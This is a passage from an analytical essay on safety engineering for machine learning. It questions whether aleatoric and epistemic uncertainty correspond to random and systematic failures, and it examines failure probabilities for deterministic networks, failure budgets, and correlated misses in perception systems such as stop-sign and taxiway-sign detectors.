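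Some aleatoric uncertainty comes from mistakes. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, the Bayes error is above zero if, for example, people label the same image differently. The paper also lists survey errors and missing data under aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the labeling instructions for the stop-sign photographs don't cover stop signs painted on billboards. Some annotators will label them as signs and some won't, and labeling more photographs under the same instructions won't remove the disagreement. A safety engineer would call this a gap in the specification, a textbook cause of systematic failure, and one more sentence in the instructions would fix it.

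### Ignorance without defects, and defects without ignorance

The second premise is stronger. A systematic failure is defined as one whose cause can be removed only by a modification, and retraining a network on better data modifies it. If the training photographs contain no snowy signs, the developer can add photographs that do, which can reduce both the epistemic uncertainty about snowy signs and the number of them the network misses.

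But in this example, training on new photographs both provides information, which reduces the uncertainty, and changes the numbers inside the network, which removes the fault. In ordinary software, these are separate steps. An engineer who discovers that a program mishandles 29 February has no epistemic uncertainty left about that fault, but the systematic failure will recur on that date until someone modifies the program. The second premise probably looks more convincing for neural networks than for other software because training combines the two steps.

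Even in a neural network, a systematic fault can remain as epistemic uncertainty disappears. Suppose somebody mistakenly tells the annotators to label the hand-held stop signs of school crossing guards as "no sign". As the network trains on more of these photographs, its epistemic uncertainty about the label approaches zero and it misses these signs more consistently, but the developers remain unaware of the mistake. Whether epistemic uncertainty reveals a systematic fault therefore depends on whether it is the network's uncertainty or the developers', and a measure that uses only the network's predictions captures the network's.

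Epistemic uncertainty can also exist without a defect. When BMW's car starts, its software lacks precise values for the wheel diameters, so its speed measurement is less reliable. Measurements during the drive reduce the uncertainty without any redesign.

### Events and states of knowledge

The main objection to the matching thesis is that failures and uncertainties are different kinds of thing. A failure is an event with a particular place, time and cause, whereas uncertainty is a state of somebody's knowledge or a property of a model. A detector can be very uncertain about an image and still get it right, or be confident and wrong. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two examples of confident mistakes, in which an image classifier assigned a probability of 83 percent to "typewriter keyboard" for one test image and 88 percent to "stone wall" for another.

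This objection also affects the step from the premises to the conclusion, because two things can share a property without being evidence about each other. A coin toss and a bit flip in a computer's memory are both hard to predict, and a probability describes each of them, but tossing coins does not show how often memory fails. A defender would have to show by experiment that a given measure of uncertainty is high where the corresponding failures are common.

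A defender can reply that safety engineers already reason about what they know. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and much of it concerns how far to trust the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini wanted engineers to express that trust as a probability. The IEC definitions also involve knowledge. According to a note that Ladkin reproduces, a major difference between the two kinds of failure is that engineers can predict failure rates arising from random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but cannot do so for systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee. On this account, a failure is systematic partly because engineers cannot accurately predict how often it will occur.

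Werling and colleagues give an example of how this reasoning works. A car has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a radar, and it brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never missed the pedestrian, another missed once and the third missed twice. The researchers treat each miss as an aleatoric event, and the unknown probabilities of a miss as epistemic. By the same rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successful projects, the expected probability of a miss after k misses in n encounters is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The three estimates are therefore

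p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002.

The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss, which has the probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

A team that tested the whole car as a single unit would need about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, an assumption Werling and colleagues make only for a first analysis.

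The reply is right that uncertainty belongs in a safety case, but it does not support the pairing. In BMW's example, both kinds of uncertainty apply to the same failures. Uncertainty about whether the camera will miss the next pedestrian is aleatoric, and uncertainty about how often it misses pedestrians is epistemic. If the camera's hardware is working correctly, IEC 61508 classifies the miss as a systematic failure, yet Werling and colleagues describe it as an aleatoric event.

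### The same problem in measurement

Metrologists, who study measurement, have their own version of the two distinctions. They divide errors into random ones, which vary between repeated measurements, and systematic ones, which stay the same. Since the early 1980s, they have also sorted the contributions to a result's uncertainty by the method used to estimate them. Type A estimates come from statistical analysis of repeated observations, and type B estimates from anything else, such as an assumed distribution based on experience.

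Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, find a "major correspondence", though not a complete one, between aleatoric uncertainty and type A and between epistemic uncertainty and type B. They also write that type A contributions represent random deviations and type B contributions represent systematic influences. Together, these claims amount to something like the matching thesis for measurements. A particular obstacle to a complete correspondence, in their view, is that machine learning, unlike metrology, has no defined way to combine uncertainties and carry them through a calculation.

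However, the guidelines of the American standards institute NIST state that the labels A and B "have nothing to do with" the terms "random" and "systematic". NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* explains that a laboratory may be able to evaluate the uncertainty from a systematic effect with statistics, and the uncertainty from a random effect by other means. NIST illustrates this with the calibration of an end gauge, a block of precisely known length. Nine sources contribute to the uncertainty, from 1.7 nanometers for the thermal expansion of the reference gauge to 25 nanometers for the reference gauge's own calibration. The total, the square root of the sum of their squares, is 34 nanometers. One version of NIST's table of these contributions shows whether each effect is random or systematic and whether its estimate is type A or type B.

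NIST also recommends against the phrases "random uncertainty" and "systematic uncertainty", on much the same grounds as the objection that failure and uncertainty are different kinds of thing. An error can be random or systematic, but it is hard to imagine an uncertainty that varies randomly. A result may also happen to have almost no error while its uncertainty is large.

NIST also points out that a random component can become systematic when someone uses the quantity differently, which is especially relevant to neural networks. If a laboratory weighs a brass weight once and stamps the result on it, the random error of that weighing becomes a fixed error for everyone who uses the weight afterwards. Similarly, a network's starting numbers are random, and the choice of training photographs is random to some extent, so two training runs produce networks with different weak spots. Once the developer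 picks one network and installs it in 100,000 cars, they all have the same weak spots. The variation between training runs is random to a developer who is about to train a network, but its results are systematic for the cars that receive it, which may explain why Delseny and colleagues can describe learned models as affected by random errors while Hunter describes their failures as systematic.

### Four cases

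NIST's four-column table suggests a way to test the matching thesis. If aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to random failure and epistemic uncertainty to systematic failure, then in a two-by-two table of uncertainty against failure, the cells for aleatoric uncertainty with systematic failure and epistemic uncertainty with random failure should be empty.

| | Random failure | Systematic failure |
|---|---|---|
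| **Aleatoric uncertainty** | Sensor noise makes the detector miss a sign in one frame | A sign looks the same to the camera as another object, so every car misses it |
| **Epistemic uncertainty** | A new chip breaks down at a rate that nobody knows well | The training photographs lack a type of sign, so every car misses it |

**Sensor noise.** The detector computes a score for each frame and reports a sign if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a distant sign's score averages one standard deviation above the threshold. If the noise is normally distributed, it pushes the score below the threshold in about 16 percent of frames, and no amount of training data makes it possible to predict which ones. If the noise is also independent from frame to frame, the detector misses the sign twice in a row about 2.5 percent of the time. A second car at the same spot, with its own sensor noise, may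 well detect the sign. This case fits the matching thesis, but only under a broad definition of random failure. A camera with no more noise than its data sheet allows has not degraded, so a strict reader of IEC 61508 would call even this miss systematic. A bit flip that corrupts the image in memory is a safer example of random failure under the wording of ISO 26262.

**Look-alike signs.** The front of one stop sign has faded so badly that the camera can't distinguish it from the blank back of a stop sign that faces the other way. Suppose that 10 percent of objects with this appearance are faded fronts. A detector that picks the more likely answer will output "no sign". More photographs would confirm the 10 percent but wouldn't help tell the two apart, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Yet the miss fits the definition of a systematic failure. Every car with this camera and software misses this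 sign every time it passes in the same conditions, so an engineer can reproduce the failure at will. Replacing the camera with another of the same model wouldn't prevent it, but adding a second sensor that picks up the remaining reflective coating would.

The difference matters for redundancy. Two identical cameras are wrong about the same objects, so for an object with this appearance, the probability that both miss a sign stays at 10 percent. A fault tree that treated the misses as independent would give 1 percent.

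**A new chip.** A manufacturer runs 1,000 chips of a new design for 1,000 hours each, and none fails. If the chips failed at a constant rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 5 percent, so the manufacturer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But it could be 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Ruling out rates above 10⁻⁸ with the same confidence would take about 300 million chip-hours without a failure. The uncertainty about the rate is epistemic, because more testing reduces it, but the breakdowns are random, and more testing does not make them less frequent.

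**A missing type of sign.** A developer trains the detector on American photographs, and a customer takes the car to Japan, where stop signs are red triangles that point down. The network was not trained on these signs, so every copy of it has the same gap. Adding Japanese photographs and retraining reduces both the uncertainty and the misses, so this case fits the second premise very well.

All four cells contain cases, including the two that would be empty if the thesis were true. The look-alike sign shows that aleatoric uncertainty can accompany a systematic failure, and the new chip shows that epistemic uncertainty can accompany a random one. A safety engineer therefore can't infer the kind of failure from the kind of uncertainty. This holds even without ontological uncertainty, the third type that *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) adds.

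Given only this camera's inputs, the uncertainty about the look-alike sign is aleatoric. A defender of the match might call it epistemic because a second sensor can resolve it. But a better camera would also remove much of the sensor noise, and if uncertainty is epistemic whenever any conceivable information could resolve it, hardly any aleatoric uncertainty remains to match with random failures.

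A weaker version of the thesis says only that aleatoric uncertainty usually goes with random failure and epistemic uncertainty with systematic failure, which single counterexamples can't refute. Under IEC 61508, however, this version doesn't help with a learned component, because every failure of the component on working hardware is systematic, whether the uncertainty was aleatoric or epistemic. If random failures also include those caused by sensor noise, whether the weaker version holds is an empirical question. The answer would depend on how much of the aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that changes from frame to frame, and how much from look-alikes that fool every car in the same way. Engineers could investigate this by driving several cars past the same signs and checking whether they miss the same ones.

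### Risk and uncertainty in Varshney's definition

Safety engineering can account for ignorance without matching it to a category of failure. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety, following the general engineering literature, as minimizing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its severity for people exceeds some threshold, so a badly chosen news story on a web page doesn't count. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probability distribution of outcomes is known. Under epistemic uncertainty, that distribution is unknown or only partly known.

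Varshney separates risk, which engineers can quantify, from uncertainty, which they can't. This resembles the distinction between random and systematic failures, since engineers can estimate a rate for random failures but usually not for systematic ones. But a new chip whose failure rate nobody knows well belongs mostly under uncertainty, even though its breakdowns are random. If a developer has tested a detector on a large and representative sample, its misses can belong largely under risk despite being systematic. If exida's account of the committee discussions is right, the committee members had something close to Varshney's distinction in mind when they separated random from systematic failures.

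Standard machine learning methods minimize average loss, which Varshney considers enough to address risk but not uncertainty. The training data may come from a different distribution than the data the system encounters in use, or they may be so sparse in some regions that the network's outputs there depend on the developer's choice of model. A system also makes only a finite number of predictions, and one of them may harm a patient or a driver even if the average loss over an unlimited number would have been very low.

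*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) shows how the two kinds of uncertainty affect a common safety measure, in which a model declines to answer and passes the case to a person. Developers usually have the model do this when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes. That makes sense where there are many training examples, because the boundary runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where there are no examples, the distance to the boundary means little, and an input can lie far from it just because the model had to put the boundary somewhere. The paper recommends always asking a person about rare combinations of features. A car that has milliseconds to react can't wait for a person, so it needs something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

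They also adapt the safety margins of mechanical engineering. Let θ be whatever the developer doesn't know about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) the risk of model h in those conditions, and R\*(θ) the risk of the best model one could choose knowing θ. The developer picks the model with the smallest worst-case ratio R(h, θ)/R\*(θ), or the smallest worst-case difference.

Suppose there are two detectors, and θ is whether the cars will meet a lot of snow. The first detector misses 1 percent of signs if there is little snow and 20 percent if there is a lot. The second misses 3 and 6 percent. The best possible detectors would miss 1 and 4 percent. The worst ratio of a detector's miss rate to the best possible rate is 20/4 = 5 for the first detector and 3/1 = 3 for the second, so a developer who minimizes this ratio should choose the second. If the developer instead puts a 5 percent probability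 on a lot of snow and minimizes the average miss rate, the first detector is better, with 1.95 percent of signs missed against 3.15.

Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that some decision theorists would always take the average, because they think probabilities can represent all uncertainty. Werling and colleagues take this approach. They write that telling aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty can be hard but "is also not crucial", since probability theory can include both in a single estimate of risk. They still use the distinction to help understand complex systems when data are limited. For the two snow detectors, the single estimate is only as reliable as the 5 percent figure used to calculate it. The first detector has the lower average as long as the probability of a lot of snow is below 12.5 percent, and a developer whose photographs all come from a warm city has little evidence about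 whether it is.

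## How a deterministic network is given a failure probability

A single estimate of risk, such as the one Werling and colleagues calculate for BMW's car, needs a failure probability for every component, including the neural network. It is not obvious that a trained network has one, because it is deterministic and so repeats its mistakes. If the stop-sign detector misses the sign in one photograph, it will miss it every time it processes that photograph.

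### The chance is in the inputs

The operational profile supplies the missing element of chance, as it does for ordinary software. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, add up the probabilities of all the inputs that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = Σ w(x) · P(x).

The sum runs over every possible image x. P(x) is the probability that the car encounters x, and w(x) is 1 if the network's answer for x is wrong and 0 otherwise.

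Suppose the detector finds every stop sign in clear weather and in rain but misses every one with snow on it. If 1 percent of the signs on a car's usual routes have snow on them, the detector's failure probability is 0.01. In a ski resort where 30 percent do, the same detector's failure probability is 0.3. A person can see the stop sign in every image, so there is no aleatoric uncertainty about the right answer, and the only randomness is in which image the detector receives next.

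Some authors use the word "aleatory" for this chance. In Zhao and colleagues' framework, the probability of failure on demand reflects aleatory uncertainty, which they describe as uncertainty in the world, and the epistemic uncertainty is the human assessor's doubt about whether a claim such as "below 10⁻⁴" is true. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, also refers to aleatoric uncertainty in the sampling of inputs. This usage makes the half of the matching thesis that pairs aleatoric uncertainty with random failure nearly true by definition, because failures occur at random whenever demands do. But a developer can't estimate this kind of aleatoric uncertainty from the noise in the network's predictions, which for the snowy signs is zero whether the failure probability is 0.01 or 0.3.

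For an ambiguous image, the formula needs the probability that the network's answer is wrong in place of w(x), which is either 0 or 1. That probability is 0.1 for objects that look like the faded sign in the previous section. Aleatoric uncertainty about the label therefore contributes to the failure probability in proportion to how often such images occur.

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, extend the account to programs that run continuously and retain memory of earlier inputs. They treat each output as a fixed function of the whole sequence of inputs so far, and divide the possible sequences into those that end in a correct output and those that don't. As the environment supplies inputs, the program occasionally receives a sequence that ends in an incorrect output. If each fault is rarely triggered, the faults act independently, the environment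 stays statistically the same, and somebody restarts the program after each failure, then a limit theorem by Grigelionis implies that the failures approach a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently at a constant rate. Engineers use the same model for hardware breakdowns, so they might not be able to tell from a failure log alone whether worn parts or a design mistake caused the failures.

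Schäbe and Braband use the example of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Another occurred when a variable that the program kept incrementing overflowed to zero, which occasionally made the software skip its safety checks. Both faults had been in the program from the start, but to an outsider the accidents looked random. Operators needed practice before they could type fast enough to trigger the first fault, so its rate could rise while the program stayed the same. Schäbe and Braband therefore let the rate vary over time. They also estimate that the machines had run for roughly 50,000 hours before the first accident, a sixth of the accident-free time that a claim of SIL 1 would have required.

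### When the same input gives different answers

Some learned systems are not deterministic. Language models, for example, usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Schäbe and Braband suggest treating a random number generator inside a program like any other outside influence. The random numbers then count as part of the input, and the definition of failure probability stays the same.

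A single failure probability doesn't show whether the mistakes recur. Two models could each answer 97 percent of questions correctly on one try, where the first always fails on the same 3 percent of questions and the second has an independent 3 percent chance of failing on every try at any question. Over four tries, the first would answer 97 percent of questions correctly every time, and the second 88.5 percent. But the second is easier to repair, because a majority vote over three tries would cut its error rate to about 0.3 percent, while the first model's would stay at 3 percent.

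Real models fall in between. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They scored 100 percent when one success in several tries was enough, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Across all 18 models, the difference between these two scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Much of the failure was therefore intermittent, although the stricter score reflects both randomness between tries and sensitivity to small changes in the question.

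Rounding can also make a network give different outputs for the same image. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order may round them differently, which can change the output for a borderline image from "sign" to "no sign". Developers usually train a network on one kind of computer and install it on another. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European aviation regulator and the company Daedalean, therefore makes it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold on the computer where the network is installed. A developer can address this by testing the network on the computer that will be used in the aircraft.

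A network that keeps learning in use is harder to deal with, because its behavior moves away from what the engineers tested. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) warns that this undermines the evidence for the network's safety. It adds that constantly reinforcing a model with common cases can steer it away from rare but important ones.

### Noise and ignorance in one budget

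In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) propose that an AI component should take up part of the budget for dangerous random failures. They call this a key difference from conventional software, which gets no numerical share.

Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measured number. The numbers for left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread σ, and those for right objects follow another normal distribution, centered higher up. The classifier outputs "left" if the number is at most z and "right" otherwise. Suppose that calling a left object "right" is the dangerous mistake. Its probability is

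α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The two distributions overlap, so some left objects will always fall above z.

At SIL 1 the probability of failure on demand must stay below 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allocate half of that to the hardware and half to the classifier. If the developer knew that m = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of z = 1.96 would make α equal to 0.025, well below the classifier's limit of 0.05.

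In practice the developer has to estimate m and σ from a sample, and either estimate may be too low. Braband and Schäbe replace them with pessimistic confidence limits, each of which has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough. They then charge everything to the same allotment:

0.05 = α + 2γ, with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

The effect on the threshold is large for a small sample. If the measured numbers of 20 left objects have a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, the upper limit is 2.43/√20, or 0.54, for the true mean and 1.55 for the true spread. The threshold becomes 0.54 + 1.96 × 1.55, or about 3.6. With 200 objects it would be about 2.4, and with 2,000 about 2.1.

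The higher threshold causes more mistakes of the other kind, in which right objects are misclassified. If the scores of right objects have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.96 misclassifies about 0.1 percent of them, and a threshold of 3.6 about 8 percent. In a car, these mistakes might cause needless stops.

The example can naturally be read in terms of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although Braband and Schäbe do not use those words. The overlap between the classes is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about m and σ, which shrinks as the sample grows, is epistemic. On this reading, both count toward the budget for random failures, whereas under the matching thesis the uncertainty about m and σ would belong with systematic failures.

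The calculation does not account for all ignorance, because it assumes that the numbers follow normal distributions, which Braband and Schäbe admit nobody can take for granted. They illustrate the danger with four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. A straight line fits all four equally well by the usual statistics, but a plot shows that one follows a curve and that the slope in another depends on a single point. They conclude that a model of the wrong form will never fit well, however long the training or good the data. They also ask whether the training data are representative and whether anyone can detect outliers, and warn that a developer without good answers might have "systematic flaws in the model".

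Assuming the wrong form of distribution matters more when the target is stricter. Suppose the left objects follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than a normal one, with the same mean of 0 and spread of 1. At the threshold of 1.96, the probability of a dangerous mistake is then 3.1 percent instead of 2.5 percent, which is still tolerable at SIL 1. At SIL 4, where the limit is 10⁻⁴, dividing the allowed failure probability in the same proportions would give α = 0.000025 and, with known parameters, a threshold of 4.06. Under the Laplace distribution, the probability of a value above that threshold is 0.0016, which is 64 times α. A sample of a few hundred objects would contain hardly any values that large, so the developer could not detect the problem from the sample.

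Adding α and γ hides a difference between them. The overlap gives every object a fresh chance of a mistake, whereas an unlucky training sample, like the single weighing of the brass weight in the previous section, leaves the same error in every copy of the network. Braband and Schäbe note that the addition only makes sense if γ is a Bayesian probability, a degree of belief about this one sample. The sum is still a fair upper estimate of the risk for a single object. For a fleet of 100,000 cars, it averages over two possibilities. Most likely all the cars have a risk below 0.05, but there is a small chance that all of them have a higher one.

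In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) hope to avoid assuming a particular distribution by using a generalization bound, a theorem which guarantees, with probability 1 − δ, that a network's true error is at most its measured error plus a margin. This resembles α + 2γ in structure, with the margin and δ covering what the developer doesn't know. But the bounds they discuss for deep networks exceeded the measured errors by orders of magnitude, and a margin that large would use up any realistic budget. The bounds still require training data that match the conditions of use. For the general case, Braband and Schäbe challenge other researchers to justify a safety claim for a classifier of points on a plane when nobody knows how the points arise. Until somebody does, they recommend a simple conventional system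 that checks every dangerous decision the AI makes and can block it.

### Twelve pictures of one sign

Pai, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, works in the opposite direction, from the safety target down to the network. The example is a system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network looks for the sign in each camera image, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 successive images. If the network misses it in seven or more, the pilots get no warning. The safety assessment limits the probability of this to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, a fairly lenient target because the pilots are also looking out for signs.

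Treating a miss as a basic event in the fault tree departs from aviation practice, which reserves such events for hardware. Pai justifies it with the sum over wrong inputs, and then assumes that each image is an independent trial with the same miss probability p. The probability of at least seven misses in twelve is

Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images the network misses. This reaches the target at p = 0.124, and Pai rounds down to a requirement of at most 0.1. At 0.1 the formula gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the target allows. A network that overlooks the sign in every tenth picture thus seems good enough for a system that may overlook one sign in 5,000.

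The result holds only if the network's errors on the twelve images are independent, but the images are taken very close together. At the maximum taxi speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 meters during the three seconds that Pai allows for the pilot's reaction, and another 20 meters while braking. The network is only required to detect the sign within 85 meters, which leaves 19 meters, or about 1.2 seconds, for all twelve images. If low sun, dirt or an unfamiliar typeface makes the network miss the sign in the first image, it will probably miss it in the next eleven.

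Suppose some misses come from causes that affect all twelve images of a sign alike, and the rest are independent. The network's overall miss rate stays at 10 percent.

| Share of misses from a cause common to all 12 images | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | one quarter |
| 0.15 percent | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | equal |
| 1 percent | 10⁻³ | 5 times |
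| 10 percent | 10⁻² | 50 times |
| All | 10⁻¹ | 500 times |

One miss in about 670 accounts for all the failures the target allows. Misses that always came in groups of exactly seven would be worse than complete agreement between the images, because the same miss rate would then lose 17 percent of the signs.

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, because images from one camera are correlated and a fixed network passes the correlation on to its answers. Pai defends the assumption on the grounds that it serves only to set the requirements. Whoever verifies the finished system has to test it on realistic, correlated images against all the requirements, including the original 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the sign as a whole. Pai adds that random behavior lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong, so requirements based on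 it describe the minimum that is tolerable.

The first part of this defense holds. A test on real approaches to real signs would expose a common cause, because the system would miss whole signs too often. The second part is weaker, because independent misses lie between the extremes but very near the good end, as the table shows. A network could meet the limit of 0.1 per image and still fall short of its real target by a factor of 500. The limit per image is therefore never sufficient on its own, and it is necessary for this design only if misses are independent.

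The shortcut may not save much testing either. Pai calculates that at least 26,393 independent samples are needed to estimate the miss rate per image closely enough, though other statistical methods might lower the number. Pictures taken a tenth of a second apart aren't independent, so the developer would need about that many separate approaches. At the same confidence of 99.9 percent, about 35,000 approaches without a missed sign would demonstrate the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ directly, without assuming anything about how the twelve images depend on each other.

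In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a tracking program loses a stationary car ahead after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash. If the detector missed 10 percent of images independently, fourteen misses in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is not credible for a camera looking at the same parked car. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) identifies correlation between observations as the key technical concern in bounding a robot's missed detections, and lowers the assumed probability of detection to allow for it. This is a safer way to set a requirement, provided someone has measured the strength of the correlation.

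### Whether a rate hides the design fault

Many safety engineers would object to giving a deterministic network a failure probability at all. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that hardware safety techniques such as fault trees assume that parts fail randomly at known rates. Software fails systematically, because of how people designed it. Khlaaf considers it technically infeasible to measure software's safety through random failures, and argues that doing so also does little to uncover the design problems that cause the failures. The scale of machine learning models and their seemingly unpredictable behavior make these problems worse.

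The charge of infeasibility is too strong. Varied inputs make failures behave like a random process even in deterministic software, as *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) also notes, and a feasible amount of testing can confirm modest targets. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports that the German rail project safe.trAIn considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate. About 460 representative demands without a failure would support that target with 99 percent confidence. Khlaaf is right that no feasible amount of testing can confirm the far stricter targets of civil aviation.

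The complaint about hidden causes is harder to answer. One detector might miss 1 percent of signs, scattered over all kinds of places and weather, while another misses 1 percent because it never recognizes the hand-held signs of school crossing guards. Both have the same failure probability, so an engineer who saw only that number would not know that the second has a fault that puts children at risk every school day and that a developer could repair. Pai's example has the same weakness, since a miss rate of 10 percent per image can occur with or without a common cause.

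Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the controversy but think probabilities suit machine learning, because arguments about its inherent uncertainty are naturally probabilistic. They would still examine the design. Evidence from development gives the assessor some initial confidence in a low failure probability, and failure-free operation then raises that confidence. To avoid optimism, they have the assessor state only what the evidence supports, for example 90 percent confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴, and calculate with the least favorable set of beliefs that fits this statement. Pai also expects regulators to demand both a numerical target and a prescribed level of development rigor.

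For conventional software, there is an elegant way to connect the two kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from the fact that a program without faults never fails, so that

P(failure) = P(the program has a fault) × P(failure, given a fault).

Careful development lowers the first factor. If an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults, its chance of surviving any number of demands is at least 90 percent. Zhao and colleagues would like to apply this reasoning to networks, where "perfect" would mean that only the Bayes error remains. But a network with no estimation error would have to be as good as the best network of its design, and no inspection of its training process could make that very likely. The argument therefore has to rest mostly on the second factor, which is again a rate.

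Measuring separate rates for separate conditions partly answers Khlaaf's objection. Thomas and Conrad describe a proposal to divide the target application scope into many small parts and check that the training data cover each part and that the network performs well in it. A separate rate for crossing guards' signs would immediately reveal the second detector's weakness. However, the method works only for causes that somebody thought to list. It also requires a lot of testing, since a scope with 1,000 parts needs 460,000 failure-free demands at 460 per part.

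## Estimates of data noise as evidence for a failure budget

Demonstrating a low failure rate takes many labeled test images. Estimating the noise in the data is much easier, because a network can output an estimate with each prediction. Under the matching thesis, a developer could count the estimated noise toward the failure budget, as with a chip's breakdown rate.

### Three ways to estimate noise

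Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, train a network to output its own variance. Suppose the network estimates the distance to a stop sign. For each image xᵢ it outputs a distance f(xᵢ) and a variance σ(xᵢ)², and training minimizes

L = (1/N) Σ [ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / (2σ(xᵢ)²) + ½ log σ(xᵢ)² ],

where yᵢ is the true distance and N is the number of images. The first term is the squared error divided by the variance, so a large error costs little if the variance is also large. On its own, this term would let the network bring the loss down to zero by outputting an infinite variance for every image. The second term grows with the variance and prevents that. For an error of 2 meters, the loss is smallest at σ = 2 meters. Nobody has to label the images by how noisy they are, because the network learns to output a high variance for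 the kinds of images on which its errors tend to be large. Kendall and Gal expect this for a picture of a featureless wall, whose distance is hard to judge.

The average entropy of an ensemble, described earlier, is a second estimate of data noise. However, it is measured in bits, while a failure budget is stated as an error rate, and the same entropy can correspond to different error rates. If half of all images are completely ambiguous and the other half perfectly clear, the average entropy is 0.5 bits and the best possible detector is wrong 25 percent of the time. If every image instead has an 11 percent chance of belonging to the less likely class, the average entropy is still 0.5 bits, but the best possible detector is wrong 11 percent of the time.

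A third method uses disagreement among people. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, start from the fact that, with two classes, the Bayes error is the average over all images of

min{p(x), 1 − p(x)},

where p(x) is the probability that image x shows a sign. Anyone who knew p(x) would choose the likelier answer and be wrong with the smaller probability. Ishida and colleagues ask many people to label each image and use their votes in place of p(x). If 45 of 50 people see a sign, the image contributes 0.1 to the average. The calculation needs neither a network nor the images themselves, which helps hospitals that can't share patients' data.

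With few voters, the estimate is too low. If an image is completely ambiguous and three people label it, they all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the image contributes 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. With one label per image, the estimate is always zero. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove that the bias is never upward, provided the votes follow the true probabilities, and that it shrinks quickly when most images are clear-cut. For a set of 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, they calculate a bias of at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas earlier theory showed only that it was below 56 points.

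Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, suggest something similar for object positions. Annotators would draw a margin of doubt around each object's edges, or developers would calculate the margin from the camera's resolution. They note that developers could then check aleatoric estimates against this margin, but not epistemic ones.

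### From noise to a charge on the budget

Under the proposed reasoning, the developer of the stop-sign detector with a Bayes error of 1 percent would average the noise estimates and get an error rate of 1 percent. Because no amount of training could lower this rate, the developer would treat it as the detector's equivalent of a breakdown rate and count 0.01 against the failure budget. Careful development would address the remaining errors.

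The noise estimate comes from a model that may be wrong. Kendall and Gal's loss is lowest when the variance predicted for a group of similar images equals their average squared error, whatever causes the error. Suppose that in fog the measured distances scatter with a standard deviation of 1 meter, and the network's predictions are also always 2 meters too short. The learned variance is then 1² + 2² = 5 square meters, and four fifths of this estimated noise comes from a fault that better training could remove. Kendall and Gal count it as an advantage that the network can reduce the influence of wrong labels by predicting a high variance for them. This is awkward for a safety engineer, because labeling mistakes would then enter the budget as noise.

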